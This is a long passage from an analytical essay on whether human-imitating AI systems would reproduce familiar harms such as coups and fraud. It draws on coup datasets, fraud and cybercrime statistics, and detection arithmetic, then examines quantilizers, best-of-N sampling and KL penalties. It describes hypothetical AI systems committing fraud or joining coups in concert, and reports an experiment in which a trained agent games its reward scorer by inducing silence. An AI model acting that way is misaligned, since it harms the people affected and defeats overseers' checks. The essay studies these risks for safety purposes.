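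Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and they count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

Later counts are similar. VOA's *By The Numbers* (2023), using an updated version of the dataset, reported 492 coup attempts up to October 2023, of which 245 succeeded. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives the same number of successes up to 2024. Soldiers deposed the governments of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, according to ADF Magazine, while an attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and warned that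 substantial revisions to their data were coming.

The success rate of one half covers only attempts in which the plotters got far enough to move openly, so it overstates the chance that a person who decides to seize a country will succeed. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments sometimes invent them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate in that dataset is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Including plots that nobody discovered would lower it further.

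The harm that follows a coup also varies. Most coups are bloodless, and Powell and Thyne mention a 1953 coup in Colombia that led to civil peace and a power-sharing agreement between rival parties. They also describe the 1975 coup in Bangladesh as the start of 25 years of violence, and suggest that the 1978 coup in Afghanistan helped bring on civil war. Not every successful coup is a catastrophe, but some have ruined millions of lives, and the people who carried them out used a method that anyone could read about.

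### How rulers protect themselves

Rulers have an unusually strong motive to prevent coups, because they may lose office or be killed if one succeeds. Political scientists call the usual precautions coup-proofing. Rulers divide the armed forces into units that watch each other, move commanders around before they can build a following, and promote officers for loyalty. These measures make it hard for officers to act together against the ruler, but they may also make it hard for officers to act together against an invader, which can weaken the country's defence.

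The threat of a coup also gives rulers an excuse for repression. Powell and Thyne cite Harvey Kebschull, a scholar of failed coups, who observed that a government may invent a plot in order to declare emergency rule or suppress a particular group. They also excluded 52 events in which the chief executive seized extra power. A head of government who gains authority to guard against plotters may then overthrow the constitution. Dai made a similar point in his answer to Cohen, that keeping a vast population under control might corrupt the people doing it.

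Warnings don't always help either. In June 2025, journalists reported that troops at the garrison near Téra in Niger were refusing missions and demanding better weapons, reliable intelligence and pay on time. Outsiders therefore knew the kind of harm, the country and one of the discontented garrisons more than a year before the attempt of 29 August 2026. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reports that the garrison still took part.

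Still, coups have become less frequent since the 1960s, which supports the view that societies can learn to contain a familiar harm. But knowledge of how coups work is probably not the main reason for the decline. Jonathan Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the poorest countries. Rich and poor governments can read the same handbooks, so the difference probably lies in wealth and what comes with it, such as institutions that soldiers expect to survive. If so, predicting a harm helps mainly where someone also has the means to prevent it.

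### How often people use a tactic, and how much damage it does

The simplest reply is that most people never do such things. Since 1950 there have been more than 12,000 country-years (one country existing for one year) and about one coup attempt for every 25 of them, each involving a tiny part of the population. An imitator that matched people's overall behaviour would almost never attempt anything of the kind.

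But how often people use a tactic is only one part of the harm it causes. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = opportunities × share of opportunities in which someone uses the tactic × chance that it works × damage when it works

Human restraint lowers the rate at which each AI system misuses its access, but it doesn't limit the number of systems. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an official with access to a company's accounts misuses it on one working day in 100,000. A firm with ten such officials could expect an incident about once in 40 years. If it replaced them with 10,000 copies of an AI system that imitated them perfectly, each as active as one official, it could expect an incident every ten working days. The firm would have a thousand times as many incidents, even though each copy would be no more likely than an official to misuse its access.

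For coups, this multiplication can overstate or understate the danger. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* cites research finding that a coup succeeds when its leaders persuade others that it will. Powell and Thyne recount that the Senegalese prime minister's attempt in 1962 failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military. A thousand isolated attempts by separate AI systems might therefore all fail, and giving each one an even chance would greatly overstate the danger. But if the systems were copies that reached the same judgement at the same moment, they might all join in, and the estimate would be far too low.

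The share is also hard to estimate because most people never get the opportunity. Dividing the number of coups by the number of human beings gives a negligible rate, but nearly all of those people commanded no troops. For an imitator with real power, the relevant rate is the one among people who had power and thought they could win. We can't calculate that rate from the coup data, which cover those who acted but not the officers who could have acted and stayed loyal. Barnett's objection to Cohen and Hutter therefore applies here too.

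Defenders of imitation can also reply that attempts at large-scale domination usually fail. Every attempt to dominate the whole world has failed, which is the historical fact behind Cohen and Hutter's first premise. But about half of open attempts to take over a single country have succeeded for at least a week. The reply is therefore a strong answer to the worry about extinction through a global takeover, but a much weaker answer to the worry about the seizure of one state.

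A failed attempt can also be extremely harmful. Nazi Germany lost the Second World War, but the war it began in Europe killed tens of millions of people. An estimate of harm that counts only successful conquests would omit those deaths.

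## The case that familiar harms are easier to foresee, detect and prevent

Someone can accept this history and still prefer AI systems that imitate people. They could argue that frauds and coups do terrible damage, but that societies have dealt with them for centuries and have courts, auditors and alarms to guard against them. Societies would have no such defences against a harm that nobody had met before. On this view, if an AI system is going to misbehave, it is better for it to do so in the ways people do.

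The reply is that people can handle familiar harms, even large ones, better than novel harms of the same size. It is most persuasive when split into three claims, because one may hold where another fails. The first is that people can foresee familiar tactics, because they can list them before anyone tries them again. The second is that people can detect these tactics in use, because they know the signs. The third is that people can prevent many of them, because the laws and safeguards already exist. All three are about how well societies cope with human offenders, and there are enough records to check them for fraud and computer crime.

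### Foreseeing tactics and motives

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes a free catalogue called ATT&CK, which describes how intruders have attacked computer networks. The catalogue groups techniques by the intruder's goal, such as getting in, stealing passwords or copying data out. A company can check which of these techniques its alarms would detect. It can also hire testers to repeat a known group's methods against its own network and see how far they get, though neither check covers techniques missing from the catalogue.

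ACFE's classification of fraud inside organisations serves a similar purpose, and three decades of cases suggest that such a list goes out of date slowly. Fraudsters have mostly used new technology for familiar purposes. Cryptocurrency featured in only 4% of cases in the 2026 survey, the same share as in 2024, and its most common uses were laundering the proceeds and paying bribes. The mix of frauds has changed more, with corruption appearing in 10% of cases in 1996 and 45% in 2026, though part of that rise may come from the survey expanding beyond the United States after its early editions.

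A catalogue can include a technique only after somebody has suffered it and noticed it. How much this matters depends on the defence. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records 63 new variants in 2025. A scanner that recognises only the code of earlier variants may miss a new one. But a company with offline backups can restore its files whichever variant locked them, so it only needs to know the kind of attack in advance.

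Foreseeing harm also involves judging who might use a tactic and when, which depends on motives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that the less human-like an AI system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a given case. This seems right. Fraud investigators rely on their familiarity with human motives, since they know what debts, grudges and missed targets can do to people. ACFE reports that 84% of the fraudsters in its survey had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, though the figure would be more useful beside the share of honest employees who show one, which may also be high. An AI system with very strange aims might show no such signs, or signs that nobody knew how to interpret.

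Carlsmith concedes that relying on strange drives to restrain systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, though he thinks safe motives don't have to resemble human ones. His essay, which he wrote shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, disputes an argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien drives and that those drives will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be alien, but he cares more about whether a system turns down opportunities to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown, in the situations it actually meets. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which can still be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human.

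His point about prediction therefore supports only part of the claim about foresight, because a system's motives and tactics may not be equally familiar. A system with a bizarre goal might raise money for it with an ordinary false invoice, and MITRE's catalogue would help against that however odd the goal. But a system with ordinary ambitions might pursue them in a way no person had thought of, and the catalogue wouldn't help much there.

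### Known patterns and anomalies

Computer security has two main ways of detecting an attack, which Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, call misuse detection and anomaly detection. In misuse detection, someone describes what a known attack looks like, and the software raises an alarm when it finds a match. In anomaly detection, the software learns a profile of normal activity, such as how long network sessions usually last and how much data they carry, and raises an alarm when something departs from it, so no one has to describe the attack beforehand.

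Anomaly detection is the only method that might catch a tactic with no precedent, but most unusual activity is innocent. For example, a company might take on a supplier in a new country, pay for an urgent repair on a Sunday, or clear six months of bills in the last week of the financial year. A rule that describes a specific fraud, such as two suppliers sharing a bank account, flags far fewer honest transactions.

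The difference matters most when offences are rare. Let *b* be the share of transactions that are fraudulent (the base rate), *d* the share of frauds that the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest transactions that it flags by mistake. Then

chance that an alarm is real = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a large company receives a million invoices a year, of which 100 are false. An anomaly detector catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A set of pattern rules catches only half of the false ones but wrongly flags just one honest invoice in 10,000. These rates are invented, but the results follow from them:

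| | Pattern rules | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| False invoices flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Honest invoices flagged | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 112 |

An investigator using the pattern rules checks three invoices for each fraud she finds. With the anomaly detector she checks 112, and after the first few weeks she may stop checking them carefully. The detector correctly clears 99% of honest invoices, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the frauds. For half of its alarms to be real while it still caught 90 frauds, it could wrongly flag only about one honest invoice in 11,000.

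This arithmetic is probably the best support for the claim that familiar harms are easier to detect. If an AI system commits a fraud that people have committed before, someone may already have a rule for it, and the alarms will be few enough to follow up. Pattern rules will miss a new kind of fraud, so the company will have to find it among thousands of false alarms.

The advantage is weaker because offenders can learn the rules too. If invoices above $10,000 need a second signature, a thief can submit several for $9,000, and the company has to write another rule for that.

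The other problem is that familiar tactics may be harder to detect as anomalies, even though they are easier to detect by matching known patterns, because human tactics include looking normal. In ACFE's survey, only 11% of frauds involved no attempt at concealment, and in 39% the offender forged physical documents. Anomaly detectors are weakest against such offenders, because a good forgery resembles a genuine invoice. A scheme that no person would think of might differ so much from ordinary business that the detector would flag it at once.

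### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

How well fraud detection works in practice is difficult to measure, because nobody can count undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, the three economists who studied whistleblowers, measures it indirectly, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, and when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the clients' books closely. Journalists also scrutinized these companies, as did short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls.

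Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred them. Their estimate needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud they had committed. It then follows that

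share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients

If, say, fraud was found at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, then normal scrutiny was exposing a third of the fraud.

Dyck and colleagues tested in several ways the assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies, which may seem unlikely given Andersen's reputation after Enron. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed fraud in 2004–2006, after the special attention to former Andersen clients had passed. The assumption that this attention exposed every fraud is surely false. But if former Andersen clients were still hiding frauds, the true share detected in normal times is lower than the estimate.

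The lowest estimate was 29%, for securities frauds that auditors exposed, and the highest was 52%, for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission took action over a company's accounts. Dyck and colleagues put most trust in the two measures that new auditors were best placed to affect: frauds that auditors exposed, and corrections of more than clerical errors in published accounts. Together these gave a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

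In an average year, 3.4% of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If 33% of such frauds come to light, this suggests that about 10% of these companies were committing one, detected or not. The estimated cost is 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Auditors exposed only 21 frauds in the sample. Every fraud in the study is alleged, because companies settle such cases before a verdict. Companies may also correct their accounts because of misconduct that falls short of fraud. The 10% figure applies a detection rate from accounting cases to securities fraud in general. Using the 47% rate that Dyck and colleagues measured for securities fraud itself would lower that figure to about 7%. By any of these estimates, though, a large part of the fraud in big, heavily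 audited companies goes unnoticed.

False accounting is a very familiar harm, so this result counts against the claim that people can detect familiar harms. It doesn't refute the claim that familiar harms are easier to detect than novel ones, because nobody knows the detection rate for novel harms. The study also gives that claim some support. Once people had a reason to look, exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients reached two to three times the rate elsewhere. The new auditors already knew what false accounts looked like, so finding more fraud took only closer scrutiny, which a company or a regulator can pay for. Spending money to look for a kind of harm that nobody can describe would probably uncover much less.

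### How long frauds last before someone notices

Even the frauds that are detected often run for a long time first. In ACFE's 2026 survey, victims caught a third of the frauds within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. Another 5% lasted more than five years, with a median loss of $1.115 million. A safeguard that eventually finds every fraud may therefore still be too slow to prevent most of the damage.

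Fraud detection seems to have become faster. The median duration of frauds in ACFE's surveys fell from 18 months in 2016 to 12 in 2022, and has stayed there. The trend is encouraging but hard to interpret, because ACFE's members choose which of their investigations to submit, and nobody knows how long undetected frauds have been running.

Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition of the survey since 1996. In the latest edition, a little over a third of tips came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and suppliers. Organisations with a formal way to report suspicions lost a median of $100,000 and found the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Tips depend on somebody coming across the particular case, often by working beside the offender, and that advantage may disappear when the offender is an AI system.

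Software that monitors transactions detected far fewer frauds than tips did, with 50 cases against 341 in ACFE's breakdown by means of detection. The frauds the software found had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 24 months for those that victims learned about from the police. ACFE concludes from figures like these that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. That may be true, but different methods also catch different frauds. Monitoring software may be quick because it finds the simple schemes that match its rules, while the police are more likely to uncover the elaborate ones that everybody else missed.

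### Preventing what people already understand

Most familiar harms already have laws, controls and sometimes insurance policies directed at them, which is strong support for the claim that they are easier to prevent. But organisations don't always use the safeguards available to them. More than half of the frauds in ACFE's survey happened because the organisation lacked internal controls or because somebody overrode the ones it had. Afterwards, 80% of the victims changed their controls. Presumably many of them could have made the same changes earlier, since the schemes were well known, but a control costs money every year and a fraud may never happen.

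The same is true of legislation. After large accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with it cost companies $19.9 billion a year. They calculate that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of large companies starting a fraud by one percentage point, from about 10% to 9%, which is a modest target. Because people can estimate what a familiar fraud costs, they can decide how much to spend on preventing it. But Congress acted only after investors had lost a great deal of money, even though false accounts were already an old problem.

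The chip in payment cards is an example of a technical fix. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds the same data every time it is read, so a thief who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so a thief who records one code can't reuse it. To speed up the change, card networks made the shop or bank that hadn't adopted the chip pay for counterfeit fraud. Counterfeiting at shop tills then fell steeply, and thieves moved to the internet, where buyers type in the card number and nothing reads the chip.

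The chip met its designers' goal by removing most of the value of a copied magnetic stripe. But it protected only one way of paying, and thieves still had reasons to steal. Whether such a change reduces crime overall depends on how much harder the next-best tactic is. The chip's designers could foresee that thieves would turn to buying goods remotely with stolen card numbers, because that tactic was already known. Being able to predict this is an advantage of dealing with human offenders, though it wasn't enough to stop the shift.

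### Losses to well-known internet crimes

The FBI's figures give a rough idea of how well familiar tactics are being prevented online. In 2025 people reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024 and about five times the total for 2020. A greater willingness to report doesn't seem to explain much of the rise since 2020, because the number of complaints grew by only about 27% over those five years. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report.

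Reported losses in the FBI's category for card and cheque fraud, which doesn't separate counterfeiting from online purchases, rose from $174 million in 2023 to $283 million in 2025, but were still less than 1.5% of all reported losses. Victims lost the most to swindlers who persuaded them to hand over money themselves, including $8.6 billion to fake investments and $2.1 billion to bogus technical support. These crimes have no safeguard like the card chip, because they exploit a person's judgement and the payment itself is genuine.

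Victims lost a further $3.0 billion to business email compromise, in which an offender typically poses as a supplier, lawyer or senior manager and asks for a transfer to a new account. Losses were $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, so the scheme has remained about as profitable even though police, banks and many employees know how it works.

Familiarity still helps the people who try to recover the money. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds before thieves can move them. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In March 2025 it froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from an elderly house buyer in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon fell for a false email and sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank remembered the earlier warning and alerted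 the city's bank, which recalled the transfer. The bank caught the fraud because it knew about the particular account as well as the general trick.

The FBI also looks for victims while they are still being cheated. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom hadn't realised anything was wrong. It estimates that these warnings saved them $226 million. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this type of fraud that year. Agents can recognise the scheme from the outside, but they reach few of its victims in time.

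Some old tricks seem to be becoming less common. In an overpayment scam, a buyer sends too much money and asks for the difference back before the original payment fails. Complaints about these scams fell by roughly half, from 4,144 in 2023 to 2,194 in 2025. Over the same period, complaints about scammers impersonating government officials more than doubled, from 14,190 to 32,424. We can't tell from these counts whether the same people switched from one scam to the other, as card thieves did.

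These figures don't show what losses would have been without existing spam filters, bank checks and public warnings. They might have been many times higher. But the figures do rule out the stronger claim that a harm becomes small once society understands it. Familiar internet crimes cause large losses, and most of those losses come from tactics that the FBI has repeatedly described to the public.

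### Defences outside the model

Most of these safeguards stand between the offender and the victim, and they work regardless of who or what wrote the fraudulent email. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the leading advocates of relying on such defences against the misuse of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people could control. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong at the points where somebody would use a model's output to cause harm, rather than in the model.

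This is appealing in cases like email, where a charity and a swindler might both ask a model for a warm, persuasive message requesting money, and the model may have no way to tell from the request which is which. A bank that sees a payment heading for an account it froze last month has much better information. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize resilience, meaning that a society should be able to withstand and recover from harm as well as try to stop it at the source. Offline backups are a small example of this policy.

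How well the policy would work depends partly on time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. They argue that new methods, the applications people build with them, and widespread adoption proceed at different speeds. In a presentation, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and useful products. If they are right, banks and regulators should have years to adjust to each new danger, as card companies did when they replaced the magnetic stripe.

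Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has drawn much criticism. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), which covers much of the same ground as an earlier critique by the essayist Scott Alexander, suggests that their view has stayed popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, the view could still be correct. A more serious objection is that if AI systems improve much faster than institutions can respond, defences like those that took decades to build against human offenders may arrive too late, even when everyone knows which ones are needed.

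Narayanan and Kapoor, who published a companion guide to the essay in September 2025, answer this by distinguishing invention from adoption. They call AI normal in the sense that a new capability has to pass through products, habits and institutions before it changes much, which has always been slow. They say a technology that is normal in this sense can still have large effects, and slow adoption is compatible with rapid progress in laboratories.

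The argument that adoption will be slow is more convincing for hospitals and banks than for criminals. A bank has to test a new system, train its staff and satisfy its regulator before relying on it, whereas a swindler can start using one right away and tolerate it failing nine times out of ten. Slow adoption could therefore hold back defenders more than offenders.

This matters less for familiar harms than for novel ones, because many of the defences are already running and the difficulty is how much they can handle. The FBI's freezing team froze more than half of the money it pursued, but it took on only 3,900 incidents in a year when the bureau received just over a million complaints. Many of those complaints involved no transfer that a bank could have frozen. Even so, if these frauds became ten times as common, the team would need far more staff and quicker cooperation from banks to keep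 its present success rate.

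## How rare harmful tactics remain when an imitator is prompted or optimised

How much existing defences would have to handle depends partly on how often AI systems use harmful tactics. A harmful tactic that few people use may not stay rare in an imitator, because people use most harmful tactics far more often in some situations than in others, and developers rarely leave an imitator as it is. They prompt it, pick the best of several answers, or train it further to score well, and any of these can make a rare tactic common.

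### Fraud rates in ordinary times and under pressure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset records 1,000,000 business decisions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. In 20,000 of the million decisions, the firm is about to miss its profit target, and 600 of those 20,000 are fraudulent.

| Situation | Decisions | Fraudulent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm about to miss its target | 20,000 | 600 | 3% |
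| All other situations | 980,000 | 400 | about 0.04% |
| Whole dataset | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A faithful imitator in a firm that is about to miss its target will commit fraud 3% of the time, 30 times the rate across the whole dataset. An imitator that committed fraud less often in that situation would be less accurate.

A prompt can make fraud more likely without asking for it, because the quarter's sales figures and the profit target are enough to condition the imitator on a firm being about to miss its target. The overall figure of 0.1% applies to the imitator only if it faces the same mix of situations as in the data, and it may not. If firms used it mainly when they were in trouble, and half of its decisions came from firms about to miss their targets, it would commit fraud in about 1.5% of decisions.

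Conditioning can also lower the rate of harmful tactics, since most situations are calmer than this one. But the rate is hardest to estimate in the situations where it matters most. For example, a prompt might add that the auditors have just left and that the manager will lose her job if the figures are bad. Fewer recorded cases match the prompt as each detail is added, so the imitator's behaviour depends more on its own prediction of what people would do.

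### Choosing at random from the best-scoring actions

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. A quantilizer would rank the actions that people might take by their expected score, then pick one at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the danger of pure maximising with a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

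Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a person in the reference population takes action *a*. The quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions until their probabilities add up to *q*, and discards the rest. (If the last action would take the total over *q*, it keeps only part of that action's probability.) The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1, so it divides each of them by *q*. An action that it keeps whole therefore has probability *D*(*a*) ÷ *q*, and an action that it discards has probability zero. For every action,

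probability that the quantilizer takes *a* ≤ *D*(*a*) ÷ *q*

If no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either. MIRI gives the example of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, which causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as the population it draws from. With *q* = 0.01, the limit is 100 times. The main attraction of the idea is that this limit covers even harms the designer never thought of. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

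The bound is strongest against actions that nobody in the population would ever take, because *D*(*a*) is then zero and so is *D*(*a*)/*q*. MIRI's summary gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, which a quantilizer would be unlikely to do because people don't do it. The bound doesn't rule out fraud, because people do commit it.

With *q* = 0.1, fraud in the invented dataset could rise to at most 1% of decisions overall, and to at most 30% of decisions in firms about to miss their targets. The rate in those firms reaches 30% if all 600 frauds among their 20,000 decisions score in the top tenth, which contains 2,000 decisions. If frauds score no better than honest decisions, only about 60 of them make the top tenth and the rate stays at 3%. The result depends on what the score measures. If it is reported profit, the frauds will probably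 be near the top, because a manager who invents sales can choose her own figure. With *q* = 0.03, the quantilizer would choose from only 600 decisions, and every one could be a fraud.

The bound also covers only one choice at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a fraud requires three decisions: registering a fake supplier, approving its invoice and disguising the payment. If a system with *q* = 0.1 quantilizes each decision separately, each step can become ten times as likely, and the whole scheme a thousand times as likely. A system that ranked complete plans and quantilized once would make the scheme at most ten times as likely, but it would have to evaluate the whole plan in advance.

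A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to have a language model write several answers and return the one with the highest score, as the online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes. This is called best-of-*N* sampling. If a fraudulent answer always outscores an honest one, the system commits fraud whenever at least one of its *N* answers is fraudulent, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the rate for a single answer:

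| Answers generated | Fraud at the overall rate of 0.1% | Fraud under pressure, at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 95% |

Nobody has trained this model to be dishonest. It writes fraudulent answers exactly as often as people would, and the selection does the rest.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines a related weakness of best-of-*N* sampling. A learned scoring system may be accurate only for typical answers, and selection then favours unusual answers that it has overrated. The paper proposes subtracting points from answers whose scores are uncertain, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. Such a penalty might well discourage bizarre answers, but a standard kind of false invoice may look typical, so it could keep its high score.

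### When a quantilizer's guarantee is worth having

A limit of ten times the population's expected harm is reassuring only if that expected harm is small. The limit might be tolerable if the population is careful accountants in an ordinary month, but probably not if it is managers who are about to miss their targets.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, specified more exactly when the guarantee applies. He split an action's value into the score the designer wrote down and a part the designer left out. If demonstrators lose at most *k* on average on the omitted part, and that part can only make things worse, a quantilizer loses at most *k* ÷ *q* on it. His essay *When to use quantilization* explains why the assumption about demonstrators is reasonable: teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but they ought not to forget the mistakes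 they often make themselves. In the fraud example, though, the demonstrators do make the mistake, and the score omits it.

If the unstated part can also be very good, the guarantee disappears. Great hidden benefits from some human actions might then cancel out equally great hidden harm from others, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions while discarding the beneficial ones. Only plain imitation would still have a guarantee. Carey thought this applied to fully general, autonomous tasks because their effects are far-reaching.

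He also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with misleading scores. In the pinball game, for example, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Judged on what the designer wanted, quantilizers trained on human play beat reinforcement learning in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. These were small experiments on systems far simpler than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest.

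### The price of a familiar tactic under a KL penalty

Developers of language models have more often used a KL penalty, which charges a model during reinforcement learning for departing from a reference model, usually the base model. The name is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trained model takes action *a* with probability *π*(*a*) and the reference model takes it with probability *β*(*a*), the divergence is

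KL = sum over all actions of *π*(*a*) × ln(*π*(*a*) ÷ *β*(*a*))

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and infinite if the trained model ever does something the reference model never would. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as an amount of evidence. If someone watched the trained model act without knowing which model it was, the divergence is how much evidence they would gain, on average, that it wasn't the reference model.

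The divergence needed to make a model always use a particular tactic depends on how often the reference model uses it. Suppose training confines a model to a set of actions that the reference model would take with total probability *p*, and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Each of these actions becomes 1/*p* times as likely as before, so the logarithm in the formula is always ln(1/*p*), and so is its average, the divergence. If the reference rate of fraud in a firm about to miss its target is 3%, a model that always committed fraud there would have a divergence of ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats. The divergence would be 6.9 nats for a tactic with a reference rate of 0.1%, and 13.8 nats for one with a rate of one in a million. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, even an extremely rare tactic can require a fairly small divergence.

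Committing fraud only some of the time requires much less divergence than always committing it. Raising the rate from 3% to 30% takes less than half a nat. The penalty is also looser than a quantilizer's limit, because it constrains an average instead of capping how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3 nats and can't commit fraud more than 30% of the time under pressure. Another model with the same divergence could commit fraud about 80% of the time if all the divergence came from raising its fraud rate.

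Whether training pushes a model that far depends on the reward. If the developer subtracts one point of reward per nat, constant fraud yields a net gain when it earns over 3.5 points more than the reference model's average decision. A larger penalty would discourage fraud, but the right size may be hard to find. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a fixed penalty did not restrain the agent once it had discovered a high-reward strategy. With a penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned to do anything useful.

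The first fraud requires 3.5 nats, but later ones require fewer, because a language model bases its predictions on the text so far. A person who has just submitted one false invoice is more likely than most to submit another, so the reference model assigns a higher probability to further fraud once the first is in the record.

A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent familiar harms, because it is small for conduct that is well recorded in human data. It should be far larger for conduct with no precedent. If the penalty works as intended, a system that misbehaves will tend to do so in ways that auditors and investigators have seen before.

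### After an unprecedented event

The penalty may not work as intended against novel conduct. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that learns by watching people whom its designers trust to avoid a particular bad outcome. It considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could produce, gives more initial weight to shorter programs, and shifts weight towards the programs that best predict the data. They then ask what a reinforcement learning agent could do under a KL penalty for departing from this imitator.

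Their theorem shows that after an unprecedented event, the agent can come as close as it likes to the highest reward available while incurring only a small penalty. The penalty is at most the sum of the lengths of the shortest programs that describe the event, the reward and one number that depends on the target and the history so far, plus a constant. Neither the amount of training data nor the character of the people in it appears in this sum. Those people might never have behaved as the agent now does.

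The proof compares two explanations of the data. In the first, people go on acting as they always have. In the second, they do so until the event occurs, and then do whatever maximises the reward. Both make identical predictions until the event, so earlier data can't distinguish them. The second needs a slightly longer program, so the imitator gives it less weight, but not zero. If its program is 20 bits longer, for example, its weight is about a millionth of the first one's, and an agent can follow it while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats.

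Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator is unlikely to treat people as perfect planners, because that is a more complicated explanation of their behaviour. An imitator on its own would act on that explanation about one time in a million. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so it can make this rare behaviour the usual one.

Unprecedented events become harder to find as data grows, but only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than every computable function that increases without limit. They ask readers to compare the simplest new thing that happened to them last month with the simplest new thing in their second month of life. They also note that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but still encounter road conditions that nobody has recorded.

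To test whether anything like this happens in practice, they trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive an automatic scorer rated each of the student's replies. Its divergence over a whole conversation was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

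With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The scorer gave each empty reply a neutral mark of 0.5, and these marks added up because many short replies fitted into one conversation. The agent used most of its allowance in the first few exchanges to establish the silence, after which the base model predicted that it would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

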